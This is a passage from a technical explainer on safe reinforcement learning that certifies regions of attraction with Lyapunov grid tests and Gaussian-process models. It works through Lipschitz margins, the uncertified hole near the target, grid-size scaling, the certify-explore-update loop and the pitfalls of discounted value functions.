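
but what it can compute is the predicted change at the grid point,

$$v(\mu_{n-1}([x],\pi([x]))) - v([x]).$$

The two differ for three reasons, and the proof bounds each of them.

Model error at the grid point can change $v$ at the next state by at most $L_v\beta_n\sigma_{n-1}([x],\pi([x]))$. The upper bound $u_n$ already includes this amount.

The dynamics may also differ between $x$ and $[x]$. The two states are at most $\tau$ apart, and the policy's actions at them are at most $L_\pi\tau$ apart, so the state-action inputs to $f$ differ by at most $(1+L_\pi)\tau$. The next states therefore differ by at most $L_f(1+L_\pi)\tau$, and the values of $v$ there differ by at most $L_vL_f(1+L_\pi)\tau$.

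Finally, $v$ itself differs between $x$ and $[x]$, by at most $L_v\tau$. Adding the last two bounds gives

$$v(f(x,\pi(x))) - v(x) \;\le\; u_n([x],\pi([x])) - v([x]) + L_{\Delta v}\tau, \qquad L_{\Delta v} = L_vL_f(L_\pi+1) + L_v.$$

The right-hand side is negative exactly when the grid point passes the stricter test

$$u_n([x],\pi([x])) - v([x]) < -L_{\Delta v}\tau.$$

So if a grid point passes, $v$ falls at every state for which it is the nearest grid point. If $v$ falls in this way at every state in a level set except the target, the level set is a region of attraction.

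In the one-dimensional example, $x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.5u_t$, $\pi(x) = -x$ and $v(x) = x^2$. On the interval from −1 to 1, $L_v = 2$, $L_f = 1$ and $L_\pi = 1$, so

$$L_{\Delta v} = 2\cdot 1\cdot(1+1) + 2 = 6.$$

With $\tau = 0.01$, the margin is 0.06.

A steeper policy needs a larger margin. For example, $u = -2x$ takes the system to the target in one step from any state within 0.5 of it. The drop in $v$ grows from $0.75x^2$ to $x^2$, but $L_\pi$ rises to 2 and the margin to 0.08. If the model is exact, the test requires $0.75x^2 > 0.06$ under the old policy and $x^2 > 0.08$ under the new one. Both conditions hold for $|x|$ above about 0.28, so the new policy passes the test at no additional states.

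A finer grid doesn't reduce the confidence level, because the band holds at all states at once with probability at least $1-\delta$. The risk that it fails somewhere on the grid is therefore at most $\delta$, whether the grid has 100 points or a billion. This argument doesn't cover the experiments, which use a fixed multiplier of 2. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that this multiplier gives a high-probability guarantee only for each state separately.

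The margin also depends on the assumed norm bound $B_g$. The Lipschitz constant of the dynamics is $L_f = L_h + L_g$, where $L_h$ is the constant for the prior model and $L_g$, which follows from $B_g$, is the constant for the unknown error. If $B_g$ is too small, both the confidence band and the margin may be too narrow.

*Lipschitz-Guided Machine Learning Framework for Accelerating Transient Stability Analysis* (2026) still uses this argument. It applies a grid cover to railway power supply systems with the constant $L_v(1+L_f)$, which has the form of $L_{\Delta v}$ when the policy is part of $f$. Its Lipschitz constants are estimates, and an estimate that is too low makes the margin too small.

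### The constant in continuous time

In continuous time, the learner tests the derivative $\dot v = v'(x)(h(x)+g(x))$, a product of two factors that both vary between grid points. For the 2016 method, Berkenkamp and colleagues bound the variation of each factor while holding the other at its largest value. The resulting Lipschitz constant of $\dot v$ is

$$L = B\,L_{\partial v} + L_v(L_h + L_g),$$

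where $B$ is a bound on the speed $|h+g|$ and $L_{\partial v}$ is the Lipschitz constant of the derivative of $v$. The first term has no counterpart in $L_{\Delta v}$, because the discrete-time test uses only values of $v$ and never its slope. For the same reason, the 2016 method requires $v$ to be twice differentiable. $L_\pi$ doesn't appear because the policy is fixed and already part of $h$ and $g$.

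For $\dot x = -x$ and $v = x^2$ between −1 and 1, the speed is at most 1, $L_{\partial v} = 2$, $L_v = 2$ and the dynamics have Lipschitz constant 1. This gives $L = 4$, which equals the steepest slope of $\dot v = -2x^2$ on the interval. But in the discrete-time example, the true change $-0.75x^2$ has a steepest slope of 1.5, a quarter of $L_{\Delta v}$. Most of the difference arises because the formula for $L_{\Delta v}$ adds the sizes of the state's and the action's effects on the next state, whereas this policy's action partly cancels the effect of the state.

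The symbol $\tau$ has a different meaning in the 2016 paper, where every state lies within $\tau/2$ of a grid point. The test is still $u_n(x) < -L\tau$, with $u_n$ now the upper bound on $\dot v$, although a margin of $L\tau/2$ would be enough. In the example $\dot x = -x$ with grid points 0.02 apart, the test with the published margin of 0.08 certifies states with $|x|$ above 0.2. Halving the margin would lower this threshold to about 0.14.

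### The hole around the target

With $\tau = 0.01$ and no model error, a grid point in the discrete-time example passes only if

$$0.75x^2 > 0.06,$$

which means $|x|$ above about 0.28. But the system halves its state at every step from anywhere in the interval, so all the failures closer to the target are false alarms. With $\beta\sigma = 0.02$, the upper bound on $v$ at the next state rises by $L_v\beta\sigma = 0.04$. The requirement becomes $0.75x^2 > 0.10$, and the limit moves out to about 0.37.

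No policy or amount of data can close this hole. Since $v$ is never negative, a step from $x$ can lower it by at most $v(x)$, so no grid point with $v(x) \le L_{\Delta v}\tau$ can pass the decrease check. Shifting the grid doesn't help, because some grid point always lies within $\tau$ of the target, where $v$ is at most $L_v\tau < L_{\Delta v}\tau$.

A finer grid shrinks the hole only slowly, because the margin is proportional to $\tau$ while the drop in $v$ near the target is proportional to the square of the distance to the target. With no model error, the limit in the example is $\sqrt{8\tau}$.

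| Covering radius $\tau$ | Grid points on the interval | Limit with no model error | Limit with $\beta\sigma = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.283 | 0.365 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.089 | 0.248 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.028 | 0.233 |

If the model is exact, using 100 times as many grid points makes the hole ten times smaller. With $\beta\sigma = 0.02$, doing so shrinks the hole by only about a third, because the limit can't fall below about 0.23 until more data reduce $\sigma$.

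The states closest to the target therefore have to be certified another way. The initial safe set $S_0$ can do this if it is a region of attraction under the current policy and covers the hole. Bobiti and Lazar prove that the system then converges to the target from every state in the level set. From a state of the level set outside $S_0$, each step lowers $v$, so the system stays in the level set. Because there are only finitely many grid points, the one that passes by the smallest margin gives a minimum drop $\gamma > 0$ per step. The system therefore enters $S_0$ within about $c/\gamma$ steps, and from there it converges to the target.

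For state-action pairs in the initial safe set, the 2017 method sets the upper end of the starting interval $C_0$ to $v(x) - L_{\Delta v}\tau$. At the target in the example, this upper end is −0.06, but the true value of $v$ after the step is 0, so the interval marks the pair as safe but isn't a valid bound on $v$. Its intersection with later intervals can be empty even if every assumption is true. Keeping the initial safe set separate and exempting it from the test, as the exploration analysis in the 2016 paper does, is cleaner.

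The system must also never leave the initial safe set. The 2016 theory uses a level set of $v$, which meets this requirement, but the pendulum experiment uses a rectangle of angles and speeds. A pendulum leaning 5 degrees and moving outward at 10 degrees per second leaves that rectangle immediately, whatever the motor does. To apply the proof, one would have to replace the rectangle with a level set inside it and check that the level set still covers the hole.

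The initial safe set $S_0$ is known to be safe only under $\pi_0$. If a new policy acts differently near the target, that guarantee no longer applies, and the grid test can't replace it there. One solution is to switch back to $\pi_0$ whenever the system enters $S_0$. Another is to prove separately that the new policy is stable near the target.

### A local proof by linearization

Such a separate proof can use the linear part of the dynamics. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *LyZNet*, a software tool for known systems in continuous time, write the closed loop as $\dot x = Ax + \rho(x)$, where $\rho$ is the nonlinear remainder. They solve $PA + A^\top P = -Q$ for $P$, the continuous-time counterpart of the matrix recipe, and take $v = x^\top Px$. Then

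$$\dot v = -x^\top Qx + 2x^\top P\rho(x),$$

which is negative wherever $2x^\top P\rho(x)$ is less than $\lambda_{\min}(Q)\|x\|^2$ and $x$ isn't zero. Here $\lambda_{\min}(Q)$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $Q$.

Both sides of this inequality are zero at the target, so a verifier that allows for rounding errors will always report a possible violation nearby. Liu and colleagues get around this with the mean value theorem, which bounds $\rho(x)$ by its derivative $D\rho$ times the distance from the target. The factor $\|x\|^2$ then cancels, and on a level set of $v$ it is enough to check that

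$$2\,\|P\,D\rho(x)\| < \lambda_{\min}(Q).$$

At the target, the left side of the condition is zero and the right side is positive, which leaves room for rounding errors. For Tedrake's system $\dot x = -x + x^3$, with $P = \tfrac12$ and $Q = 1$, the condition is $3x^2 < 1$. It certifies $|x|$ below about 0.58, while the true region extends to 1. This is large for a local argument, and a grid check could then start well outside the hole it leaves around the target.

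If the dynamics are unknown, this proof also needs a bound on the derivative of the model error near the target, since an error in the linear part $A$ can make a stable system look unstable or an unstable one look stable. Even with known dynamics, the local step can be difficult. Bobiti and Lazar check their local Lyapunov functions with a numerical optimizer, which can miss a violation. They could not certify any local function this way for a model of an engine's fuel control, so they instead used optimization to check the cells that had failed the grid test.

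Many methods assume that the states near the target are safe. *Data-driven approximation of regions of attraction* (Khattabi, Tacchi-Bénard and colleagues, 2026) also assumes this for a small set around the target. It uses Lipschitz constants without a Gaussian process. Each exact measurement of the dynamics bounds their values at other states, and these bounds loosen with distance. The method uses a linear program to search for a Lyapunov function that decreases under all dynamics the bounds allow.

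Another option is to leave the hole open and accept a weaker guarantee. Siegelmann, Paganini and Mallada (2026), in *Stability Analysis and Data-driven Verification via Recurrent Lyapunov Functions*, prove only that the system reaches a small neighbourhood of the target and stays close to it. Their method simulates one trajectory from the centre of each cell and checks that every trajectory starting in the cell comes closer to the target within a set time. Cells at the edge of an inner ball of radius $\varepsilon$ must be smaller than $\varepsilon$, so if all cells are the same size, covering a region of radius $R$ in $d$ dimensions takes on the order of $(R/\varepsilon)^d$ cells. If cell size is proportional to distance from the target, the number grows only with $\log(R/\varepsilon)$, though still exponentially with $d$.

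### The edge of the level set

The 2017 theorem requires the test to hold at the grid points inside $V(c)$. However, the grid point nearest to a state just inside the edge may lie just outside, in which case the proof relies on an untested grid point.

This gap makes the theorem false as stated. In the one-dimensional example, take the unstable policy $u = x$ and a grid with spacing 0.02 that includes 0. The level set $V(0.0003)$ reaches only to about ±0.017, so its only grid point is the target, which the theorem's definition of $V(c)$ excludes. With no grid points to test, the condition holds automatically and the theorem certifies the set, even though the state grows by half at every step under this policy.

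The repair is simple. If $x$ is in $V(c)$, then

$$v([x]) \le v(x) + L_v\tau \le c + L_v\tau,$$

so its nearest grid point lies in $V(c + L_v\tau)$. To certify $V(c)$, the learner should therefore test all grid points in this slightly larger set, the target included. In the example, the larger set reaches to about ±0.14, and all its grid points fail.

With both corrections, the theorem requires a region of attraction $S_0$ inside $V(c)$. Every grid point in $V(c+L_v\tau)$ must pass the test unless all states within $\tau$ of it lie in $S_0$. The grid point nearest to any state in $V(c)$ outside $S_0$ then passes, so the argument for joining the two pieces applies. In the example, with $\tau = 0.01$ and no model error, an initial safe set from −0.3 to 0.3 is large enough for the grid to cover the rest of the interval.

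The edge correction usually shrinks the certified region only slightly. Suppose that, outside the hole, the failing grid point closest to the target is at $x = 0.8$, where $v = 0.64$. Since $L_v\tau = 0.02$, the learner can certify only levels below 0.62, which moves the edge of the region from 0.8 to about 0.79.

Bobiti and Lazar make the same kind of correction, but start from the cells that fail the test. For each of these cells, they compute a lower bound on $v$, again by subtracting a Lipschitz term from the value of $v$ at the centre. The certified level is the smallest of these bounds, so that the level set touches none of the failing cells. In a two-dimensional example with coarse cells, their method gives a level of 2.32, while the largest level that fits is 2.805. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) uses a verifier on a cube around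 each grid point instead of a Lipschitz margin. If the verifier finds a possible violation in a cube, the method discards that grid point and all points at higher levels of $v$.

Berkenkamp and colleagues assume that the dynamics never take the system out of the state space $\mathcal{X}$, which the grid covers completely. In practice, the grid covers a box that the machine can leave, so the level set must also fit inside the box. Bobiti and Lazar compute a separate limit on the level to ensure this. In one of their three-dimensional examples, this limit is 1.846, slightly stricter than the limit of 1.858 from failing cells.

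### The number of grid points

Suppose the state space is $[-1,1]^d$, with a regular grid that divides it into cubes of side $s$ and has a point at the centre of each. The corners of a cube are farthest from its centre, at a distance of $s/2$ in each coordinate and so $ds/2$ in the 1-norm. For this to equal $\tau$, the side has to be $s = 2\tau/d$. There are $2/s$ cubes along each axis, so the grid has

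$$\left(\frac{2}{s}\right)^d = \left(\frac{d}{\tau}\right)^d$$

points. With $\tau = 0.01$, this is 100 points for one dimension, 40,000 for two and about $2.6\times10^{10}$ for four. The pendulum has two state coordinates, and a cart with a pendulum on top has four.

A more efficient arrangement of points can reduce these numbers, but they still grow exponentially with the dimension. In the 1-norm, the states within $\tau$ of a point have volume $(2\tau)^d/d!$. Since the whole space has volume $2^d$, any grid needs at least $d!/\tau^d$ points. In four dimensions with $\tau = 0.01$, this lower bound is 2.4 billion points.

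Each grid point also requires a prediction from the Gaussian process, including its standard deviation. At a million predictions per second, the regular four-dimensional grid would take about seven hours, and a six-dimensional grid with the same covering radius would take almost 1,500 years. The learner also has to repeat the check to benefit from new data or to certify a new policy. Since the test at one grid point doesn't depend on the others, the tests can run in parallel, as Bobiti and Lazar point out. Berkenkamp and colleagues add that the check doesn't have to run in real time, because the machine can safely use a certified policy for as long as it takes to check the next one. They suggest adaptive grids for systems with more dimensions.

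A smaller hole around the target requires more grid points, because the covering radius $\tau$ has to shrink with the square of the hole's radius. Halving the hole's radius makes $\tau$ four times smaller and so requires $4^d$ times as many points. If the initial safe set in the example covers only states within 0.1 of the target, $\tau$ must be less than 0.00125. With the same constants, that takes about 800 points in one dimension, 2.6 million in two and $10^{14}$ in four. A larger initial safe set can therefore reduce computation time far more than a faster computer could.

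## The learning loop: certify, measure safely, improve the policy

The grid test certifies a region for one policy and one set of measurements. To enlarge the region, a learner measures the dynamics inside it, updates the Gaussian process and runs the test again. In 2016, Berkenkamp and colleagues put these steps in a loop for a fixed policy, and their 2017 loop also changes the policy.

### The loop for a fixed policy

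Each round of the 2016 loop has four steps:

1. Find the largest level $c_n$ for which all grid points in $V(c_n)$ pass the grid test.
2. Take $V(c_n)$ together with the initial safe set as the certified region.
3. Find the state in this region where the standard deviation $\sigma_{n-1}$ is largest, bring the machine there, and measure how it moves under the policy.
4. Add the measurement to the Gaussian process.

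The first step is to find the highest level of $v$ at which every grid point in the level set passes. If all grid points in a level set pass, so do those in every smaller level set. A binary search can therefore find this level by moving higher after a pass and lower after a failure. The result lies just below the lowest value of $v$ among the failing grid points.

The grid test always fails close to the target, so the learner has to count the initial safe set as passing. The *Lyapunov* class in safe_learning, the Python library that accompanies the 2017 paper, does this by default for any states the user marks as safe in advance.

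Berkenkamp later capped $c_n$ at the lowest value that $v$ takes at any forbidden state, to keep the machine away from those states. In the one-dimensional example with $v = x^2$, if the machine must not go beyond 0.5 in either direction, $c_n$ must stay below 0.25, however many grid points pass.

A grid point that passed the test before may fail it after new data are added. The confidence band holds in all rounds simultaneously, so the learner can still keep the old region as long as the policy has not changed.

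The third step picks the most uncertain state, whether or not a measurement there is likely to enlarge the region. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that measuring only near the edge of the region uses less data and keeps the guarantees.

The policy moves the machine towards the target, so the learner needs other actions to move it outward to the chosen state. But the 2016 model predicts only what happens under the policy. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume that a separate control method moves the machine there, and note that any such method is safe if it switches to the policy at the edge of the region. In continuous time this works because the machine can't leave without crossing the edge, where the policy lowers $v$. If some states can't be reached this way, the learner has to choose from those that can.

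In discrete time, a single action can move the machine from well inside the region to outside it, so switching at the edge may be too late. The learner needs a forecast for each action before trying it. The 2017 model provides one because its inputs are state-action pairs.

### How one grid point limits the region

In the one-dimensional example, the next state is $x + 0.5u$ and the policy is $u = -x$. The grid spacing is 0.02, which makes the Lipschitz margin 0.06, and the initial safe set runs from −0.4 to 0.4. If $\beta\sigma$ is 0.12 everywhere before any measurements, the grid points from 0.42 to 0.62 and their negatives fail, so the certified region is just the initial safe set.

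Measurements inside that set reduce the uncertainty beyond its edge, which allows a larger region and measurements farther out. Suppose that after a few rounds, the point at 0.62 is the only one outside the initial safe set that still fails:

| State $x$ | $v(x)$ | $\beta\sigma$ | Upper bound $u_n$ | Must be below $v(x) - 0.06$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 0.336 | 0.085 | 0.254 | 0.276 | passes |
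| 0.60 | 0.360 | 0.103 | 0.296 | 0.300 | passes |
| 0.62 | 0.384 | 0.115 | 0.326 | 0.324 | fails |
| 0.64 | 0.410 | 0.119 | 0.340 | 0.350 | passes |
| 0.66 | 0.436 | 0.120 | 0.349 | 0.376 | passes |

The points from 0.64 outward pass although the learner has hardly any data there, because the policy lowers $v$ more when the system starts farther out. But they don't enlarge the certified region, since every level set that contains them also contains 0.62. With the correction for the edge of the level set, $c_n$ must stay below about $0.384 - 0.02 = 0.364$. At $c_n = 0.36$, the certified region is the interval from −0.6 to 0.6.

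One more measurement can remove this limit. The point at 0.62 passes once $\beta\sigma$ there falls below about 0.114. A measurement at 0.6, which is inside the certified region, should reduce it well below that. Every grid point outside the initial safe set then passes, and the certified region expands to the whole interval from −1 to 1.

A new policy can have the same effect without new data. Under $u = -1.2x$, cut off at −1, the margin rises to 0.064, but the predicted next state from 0.62 falls from 0.31 to 0.248. With the same $\beta\sigma$, the upper bound is 0.292, below the required 0.320. This works only if the model's uncertainty is about as low for the new actions as for the old ones. The machine can keep using the old policy inside the initial safe set.

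### The loop with a changing policy

In the 2017 paper, Berkenkamp and colleagues give an idealised loop for mathematical analysis and a practical one for experiments. Each round of the practical loop has five steps:

1. Update the policy. Call the result $\pi_n$.
2. Find the largest level $c_n$ for which all grid points in $V(c_n)$ pass the test under $\pi_n$.
3. Determine the safe state-action set $S_n$, which contains the pairs that the machine can try without leaving $V(c_n)$.
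4. Pick the pair in $S_n$ with the widest confidence interval for $v$ at the next state, and drive the machine to that state, with $\pi_n$ as a backup.
5. Apply the chosen action, measure the next state, and add the measurement to the Gaussian process.

Two sets of state-action pairs play a part in this loop. The set $D_n$ contains the pairs that pass the grid test:

$$D_n = \{(x,u) : u_n(x,u) - v(x) < -L_{\Delta v}\tau\}.$$

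Here $x$ is a grid point and $u$ can be any action. To certify $V(c)$, the learner needs a policy whose pairs $(x,\pi(x))$ lie in $D_n$ at all grid points in the level set, apart from those that the initial safe set covers. The safe state-action set is

$$S_n = \{(x,u) : x \in V(c_n),\; u_n(x,u) \le c_n\}.$$

A pair in $S_n$ may raise $v$ as long as the next state is still in the certified region, because $\pi_n$ can bring the machine back to the target from there.

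For example, take $c_n = 0.36$ and suppose that the machine is at $x = 0.2$ and the candidate action is $u = 0.4$. The predicted next state is 0.4. If $\beta\sigma = 0.05$ for this action, the upper bound on $v$ at the next state is $0.16 + 2\times0.05 = 0.26$. The pair is not in $D_n$, because $v$ rises from 0.04 to about 0.16. But 0.26 is below 0.36, so the pair is in $S_n$ and the learner may try it.

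At $x = 0.5$, with the same $\beta\sigma$, $D_n$ contains the actions from −1 to just under −0.4, while $S_n$ contains those from −1 to about 0.02. Trying an action of zero once does no harm, although it would be useless as a policy.

Inside the certified region, every pair in $D_n$ is also in $S_n$, because the upper bound on $v$ at the next state is below $v(x)$, which is at most $c_n$. Outside the region, a pair in $D_n$ may not be in $S_n$. At $x = 0.8$ with $\beta\sigma = 0.12$, the policy's action of −0.8 passes the grid test, but the upper bound on $v$ at the next state is 0.40, so the machine might land just outside the certified region, where nothing guarantees its return.

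The condition for $S_n$ has no Lipschitz margin because the learner can check a trial at the exact state and action it is about to use. A policy needs the margin because it also has to work at all the states between the grid points.

### Driving to the measurement

If the learner could use only pairs in $D_n$, every step would lower $v$, and the machine would end up near the target and stay there. The larger set $S_n$ also allows steps that raise $v$, so the machine can move away from the target again. With $\beta\sigma = 0.05$ for the outward actions, the machine can go from 0 to 0.2 with $u = 0.4$, then to 0.4 with the same action, then to 0.5 with $u = 0.2$. The upper bounds on $v$ for these three steps are 0.14, 0.26 and 0.35, all below 0.36.

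Before each step, the learner checks the next action at the state the machine has reached. At $x = 0.4$, another push of $u = 0.4$ would have an upper bound of 0.46, so the learner rejects it and either tries a weaker push or applies $\pi_n$, which brings the machine back to about 0.2. Berkenkamp and colleagues call $\pi_n$ a backup policy when it is used this way. Any exploration method that steers the machine towards uncertain states will work, provided that the learner switches to $\pi_n$ whenever a proposed action has an upper bound above $c_n$.

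The backup is always available because each trial ends inside a region of attraction of $\pi_n$. The learner can therefore keep running trials or stop at any point. If the confidence band is right, the learner never has to test whether the machine can recover.

The bound $u_n$ doesn't account for random disturbances during a trial. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) shows that some simulated trajectories become unsafe when controls are chosen without considering such disturbances.

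Choosing the widest interval means choosing the pair where the model's prediction of $v$ is least certain. If the same Lipschitz constant $L_v$ applies everywhere and the learner uses only the latest interval, the width is $2L_v\beta_n\sigma_{n-1}$, so the widest interval belongs to the pair with the largest standard deviation, as in the 2016 rule. With local Lipschitz constants, the same standard deviation gives a wider interval where $v$ is steep, since an error in the dynamics changes $v$ more there.

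The learner can find a suitable pair by sampling, without listing all of $S_n$. The *get_safe_sample* function in *safe_learning* draws states at random from the certified region, adds small changes to the policy's actions, discards the pairs that might lead out of the region, and returns the most uncertain of the rest. In the *safe_learning* pendulum script, the changes are at most 0.02 in either direction, on a scale where the motor's range is −1 to 1. Berkenkamp and colleagues restrict the actions because the policy changes only a little in each round, so data about very different actions would seldom help to certify the next policy.

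The script also evaluates the simulated pendulum directly at the chosen state and action, without first driving it to that state. The experiment therefore tests whether the selected pairs are safe, but not whether an exploration method can reach them.

### Updating the policy

Ideally, the policy update would find the largest region that the current data can support:

$$\pi_n, c_n = \operatorname*{argmax}_{\pi\in\Pi_L,\; c>0} c \quad\text{such that } (x,\pi(x)) \in D_n \text{ for all grid points } x \in V(c),$$

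where $\Pi_L$ is the class of policies with Lipschitz constant $L_\pi$. If the learner could choose the action at each grid point separately, this would be easy. It would look for any action in $D_n$ at each point, and stop at the first level where some point has none. But the Lipschitz condition ties the actions at neighbouring points together, and the policy is usually a neural network, whose parameters affect its actions everywhere at once. Berkenkamp and colleagues call the problem intractable in general.

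The ideal problem also ignores performance. As Berkenkamp notes, the learner can switch to any Lipschitz policy inside $D_n$ without shrinking the region, so it can often choose one that performs better. Suppose more data have reduced $\beta\sigma$ to 0.05 at $x = 0.6$ in the example. Every action from −1 to just under −0.31 then passes the test there. The learner can choose −1 for a quick return or an action close to −0.31 to reduce the load on the motor.

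The practical loop replaces the ideal problem with a cost that gradient descent can reduce. Let $r(x,u)$ be the cost of a single step, and let $J(x)$ be the estimated total cost from $x$ onward, with a discount factor $\gamma$ that reduces the weight of later steps. The policy update minimises

$$\sum_{x} \Bigl[\, r(x,\pi(x)) + \gamma J\bigl(\mu_{n-1}(x,\pi(x))\bigr) + \lambda\bigl(u_n(x,\pi(x)) - v(x) + L_{\Delta v}\tau\bigr)\Bigr]$$

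over the parameters of the policy, where the sum runs over the grid points. The first two terms are the cost of the next step and the predicted cost of everything after it. The last term is a penalty on the decrease condition. Its bracket is negative if the grid point passes the test and positive if it fails, and the multiplier $\lambda$ sets its weight, which is 1 in the experiments.

The penalty steers the policy towards actions that lower $v$. Because $u_n$ contains the term $L_v\beta_n\sigma_{n-1}$, the penalty also steers the policy away from actions the model is uncertain about. It discourages steep policies too, because $L_{\Delta v}$ grows with $L_\pi$.

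The total penalty can be low even when a grid point fails. In the table above, the five brackets are about −0.022, −0.004, +0.002, −0.009 and −0.027. They add up to −0.06, but the positive one is enough to limit the certified region. An exact treatment of the constraints would use a separate multiplier for each grid point, so that a surplus at one couldn't make up for a failure at another.

The loop fixes the new policy, runs the grid test on it, and lets the machine explore only inside the resulting region, so safety doesn't depend on the optimisation. If gradient descent ends in a poor policy, the region is small, but the certificate is still valid. If the region shrinks, the learner can return to the previous policy, whose certificate still holds. For example, if the old policy has $c_n = 0.36$ and the new one reaches only 0.30 with the same $v$, the learner keeps the old one and collects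 more data with it.

The pendulum script runs five rounds. In each, it takes ten measurements, updates the policy with 200 gradient steps, and then recomputes the certified region. It has no step that restores the previous policy if the region shrinks. The *Lyapunov* class has an option to keep earlier safe states without checking them again. This is sound only while the policy stays the same, so those states need a new check after a policy update.

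### The value function as a Lyapunov candidate

In the mathematical analysis, $v$ is given. In the experiments, Berkenkamp and colleagues use the total future cost $J$ as $v$. $J$ is known in reinforcement learning as the value function. Using it takes almost no extra work, because the policy update needs $J$ anyway.

Write $x'$ for the next state $f(x,\pi(x))$. Without discounting, the total falls at each step by the cost of that step, which is positive away from the target:

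$$v(x) = r(x,\pi(x)) + v(x') > v(x').$$

The 2017 paper misprints the last relation as $\le$, which would mean that $v$ never falls. The grid test uses the correct direction.

Discounting causes a more serious problem. The paper's argument has no discount factor, but the $J$ in its policy update does. With discounting, the value function satisfies $J(x) = r(x,\pi(x)) + \gamma J(x')$, so its change over one step is

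$$J(x') - J(x) = (1-\gamma)J(x') - r(x,\pi(x)).$$

The value therefore falls only where

$$r(x,\pi(x)) > (1-\gamma)\,J(x').$$

Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), any positive step cost is enough. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the step cost has to exceed a tenth of the value of the next state.

This condition can fail even for a policy that brings the machine back to the target. Suppose a machine needs two steps to return, the first with cost 1 and the second with cost 4. Without discounting, the total cost falls from 5 to 4 after the first step. With $\gamma = 0.5$, it rises from $1 + 0.5\times4 = 3$ to 4, and $v$ falls only if $\gamma$ is above 0.75. The same can happen with a pendulum if the cost depends on speed. A leaning pendulum at rest has a low cost at first, but it has to speed up to return, which raises the cost.

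Equivalently, the condition requires the present cost to exceed a weighted average of the present and all later costs. The cost $t$ steps ahead has weight $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$, and the weights add up to 1. A discounted value function therefore rises whenever the cost during the return increases enough before it decreases.

A discounted value function can even be finite for a policy that never returns. In the one-dimensional example, let the step cost be $x^2$ and $\gamma = 0.8$, and ignore the ends of the interval:

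| Policy | Next state | $J(x)$ | $(1-\gamma)J(x')$ | Does $J$ fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u = -x$ | $0.5x$ | $1.25x^2$ | $0.06x^2$ | yes |
| $u = 0$ | $x$ | $5x^2$ | $x^2$ | no, it stays the same |
| $u = 0.2x$ | $1.1x$ | $31.25x^2$ | $7.56x^2$ | no, it rises |

All three functions are zero at the target and positive elsewhere, so each is a Lyapunov candidate, but only the first satisfies the decrease condition. Berkenkamp repeats the claim that the value function is a Lyapunov function if every step away from the target has a positive cost. The claim is true without discounting wherever the total cost is finite, but it can fail with discounting.

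Berkenkamp and colleagues add further errors through two approximations. They compute $J$ for the Gaussian process's mean prediction rather than the true dynamics, and they represent $J$ by a function that is linear on each piece of a triangulated state space. The triangulation lets a graph search quickly check whether $v$ has the shape they assume, with its only minimum at the target.

None of these errors makes the certificate unsafe, because the grid test compares $v$ at the next state with $v$ at the current one, whatever $v$ is. A badly chosen candidate makes more grid points fail and the region smaller. But more data can't fix a candidate that fails because of discounting, because the value would rise at the same states even with a perfect model. The solution is a larger $\gamma$, a different policy or a different $v$.

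The discount factor $\gamma$ also affects training. According to a script in *safe_learning* for a pendulum on a cart, a low $\gamma$ favours a well-behaved value function, while a high $\gamma$ favours policies with a larger region of attraction. When $\gamma$ is low, costs far in the future carry little weight, so a policy that lets the pole fall slowly can score almost as well as one that keeps it up.

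The pendulum script recomputes $J in each round because $J$ depends on the policy and the model. The levels $c_n$ from different rounds are therefore not comparable. For example, if $v$ doubles everywhere, $c_n$ doubles too, but the region stays the same. To tell whether an update has shrunk the region, the learner has to compare the sets of states themselves.

The new region may leave out some states of the old one, even if it is larger. If the machine is in one of those states when the new policy is ready, the learner can keep running the old policy and switch once the machine enters the new region. When $v$ changes, the old confidence intervals for $v$ at the next state no longer apply, so the learner can't intersect them with the new ones. It has to recompute the intervals from the Gaussian process, whose measurements remain valid under any policy and any $v$.

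## What the exploration theorem guarantees

A learner could keep its machine safe by never leaving the initial safe set, so safety alone doesn't make the learning loop useful. In the 2017 paper, Berkenkamp and colleagues also prove that an idealised version of the loop enlarges its region until it has explored at least as much as an oracle. The oracle is a hypothetical learner that obeys the same safety rules but has more accurate knowledge.

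In the idealised version, $v$ stays fixed, and the actions come from a finite grid, as the states do. The set $S_0$ contains the pairs $(x,\pi_0(x))$ for the states in the initial safe set. Write $\mathcal R_\pi$ for the true region of attraction under the policy $\pi$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, three statements hold together:

1. $V(c_n) \subseteq \mathcal R_{\pi_n}$. The certified region lies inside the true region of attraction of the current policy.
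2. $f(x,u) \in \mathcal R_{\pi_n}$ for all $(x,u) \in S_n$. Every action that the learner may try leaves the machine in that true region.
3. $\overline R_\varepsilon(S_0) \subseteq S_n \subseteq \overline R_0(S_0)$. The learner can safely try every pair that an oracle with accuracy $\varepsilon$ can try, and it accepts no pair that an oracle with perfect accuracy would reject.

The first two statements repeat the safety argument for the loop and need the same corrections at the edge of the level set and around the target. The third statement is new. It is printed as holding for every $n > 0$, but a learner without data can't match the oracle, and the proof gives the left-hand inclusion only from some number of measurements $n^*$ onward.

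### What the oracle can do

The oracle starts from $S_0$. For every pair in its current set $S$, it has the value of $v$ at the next state to within $\varepsilon$. It then performs three operations.

It first extends the decrease condition to nearby pairs. If it knows the drop in $v$ at $(x,u)$, the Lipschitz constant limits how much smaller the drop can be at another pair $z'$. The pair $z'$ passes if

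$$v(f(x,u)) - v(x) + \varepsilon + L_{\Delta v}\|z' - (x,u)\|_1 < -L_{\Delta v}\tau.$$

Next, it searches for the largest level set $V(c)$ for which some policy in $\Pi_L$ uses only passing pairs at the grid points in $V(c)$. Pairs in $S_0$ count as passing.

Finally, it adds the pairs that have become safe to try. These are the pairs $z'$ whose state lies in $V(c)$ and for which some known pair $z$ satisfies

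$$v(f(z)) + \varepsilon + L_vL_f\|z' - z\|_1 \le c.$$

The oracle repeats these operations until its set stops growing. The result is $\overline R_\varepsilon(S_0)$.

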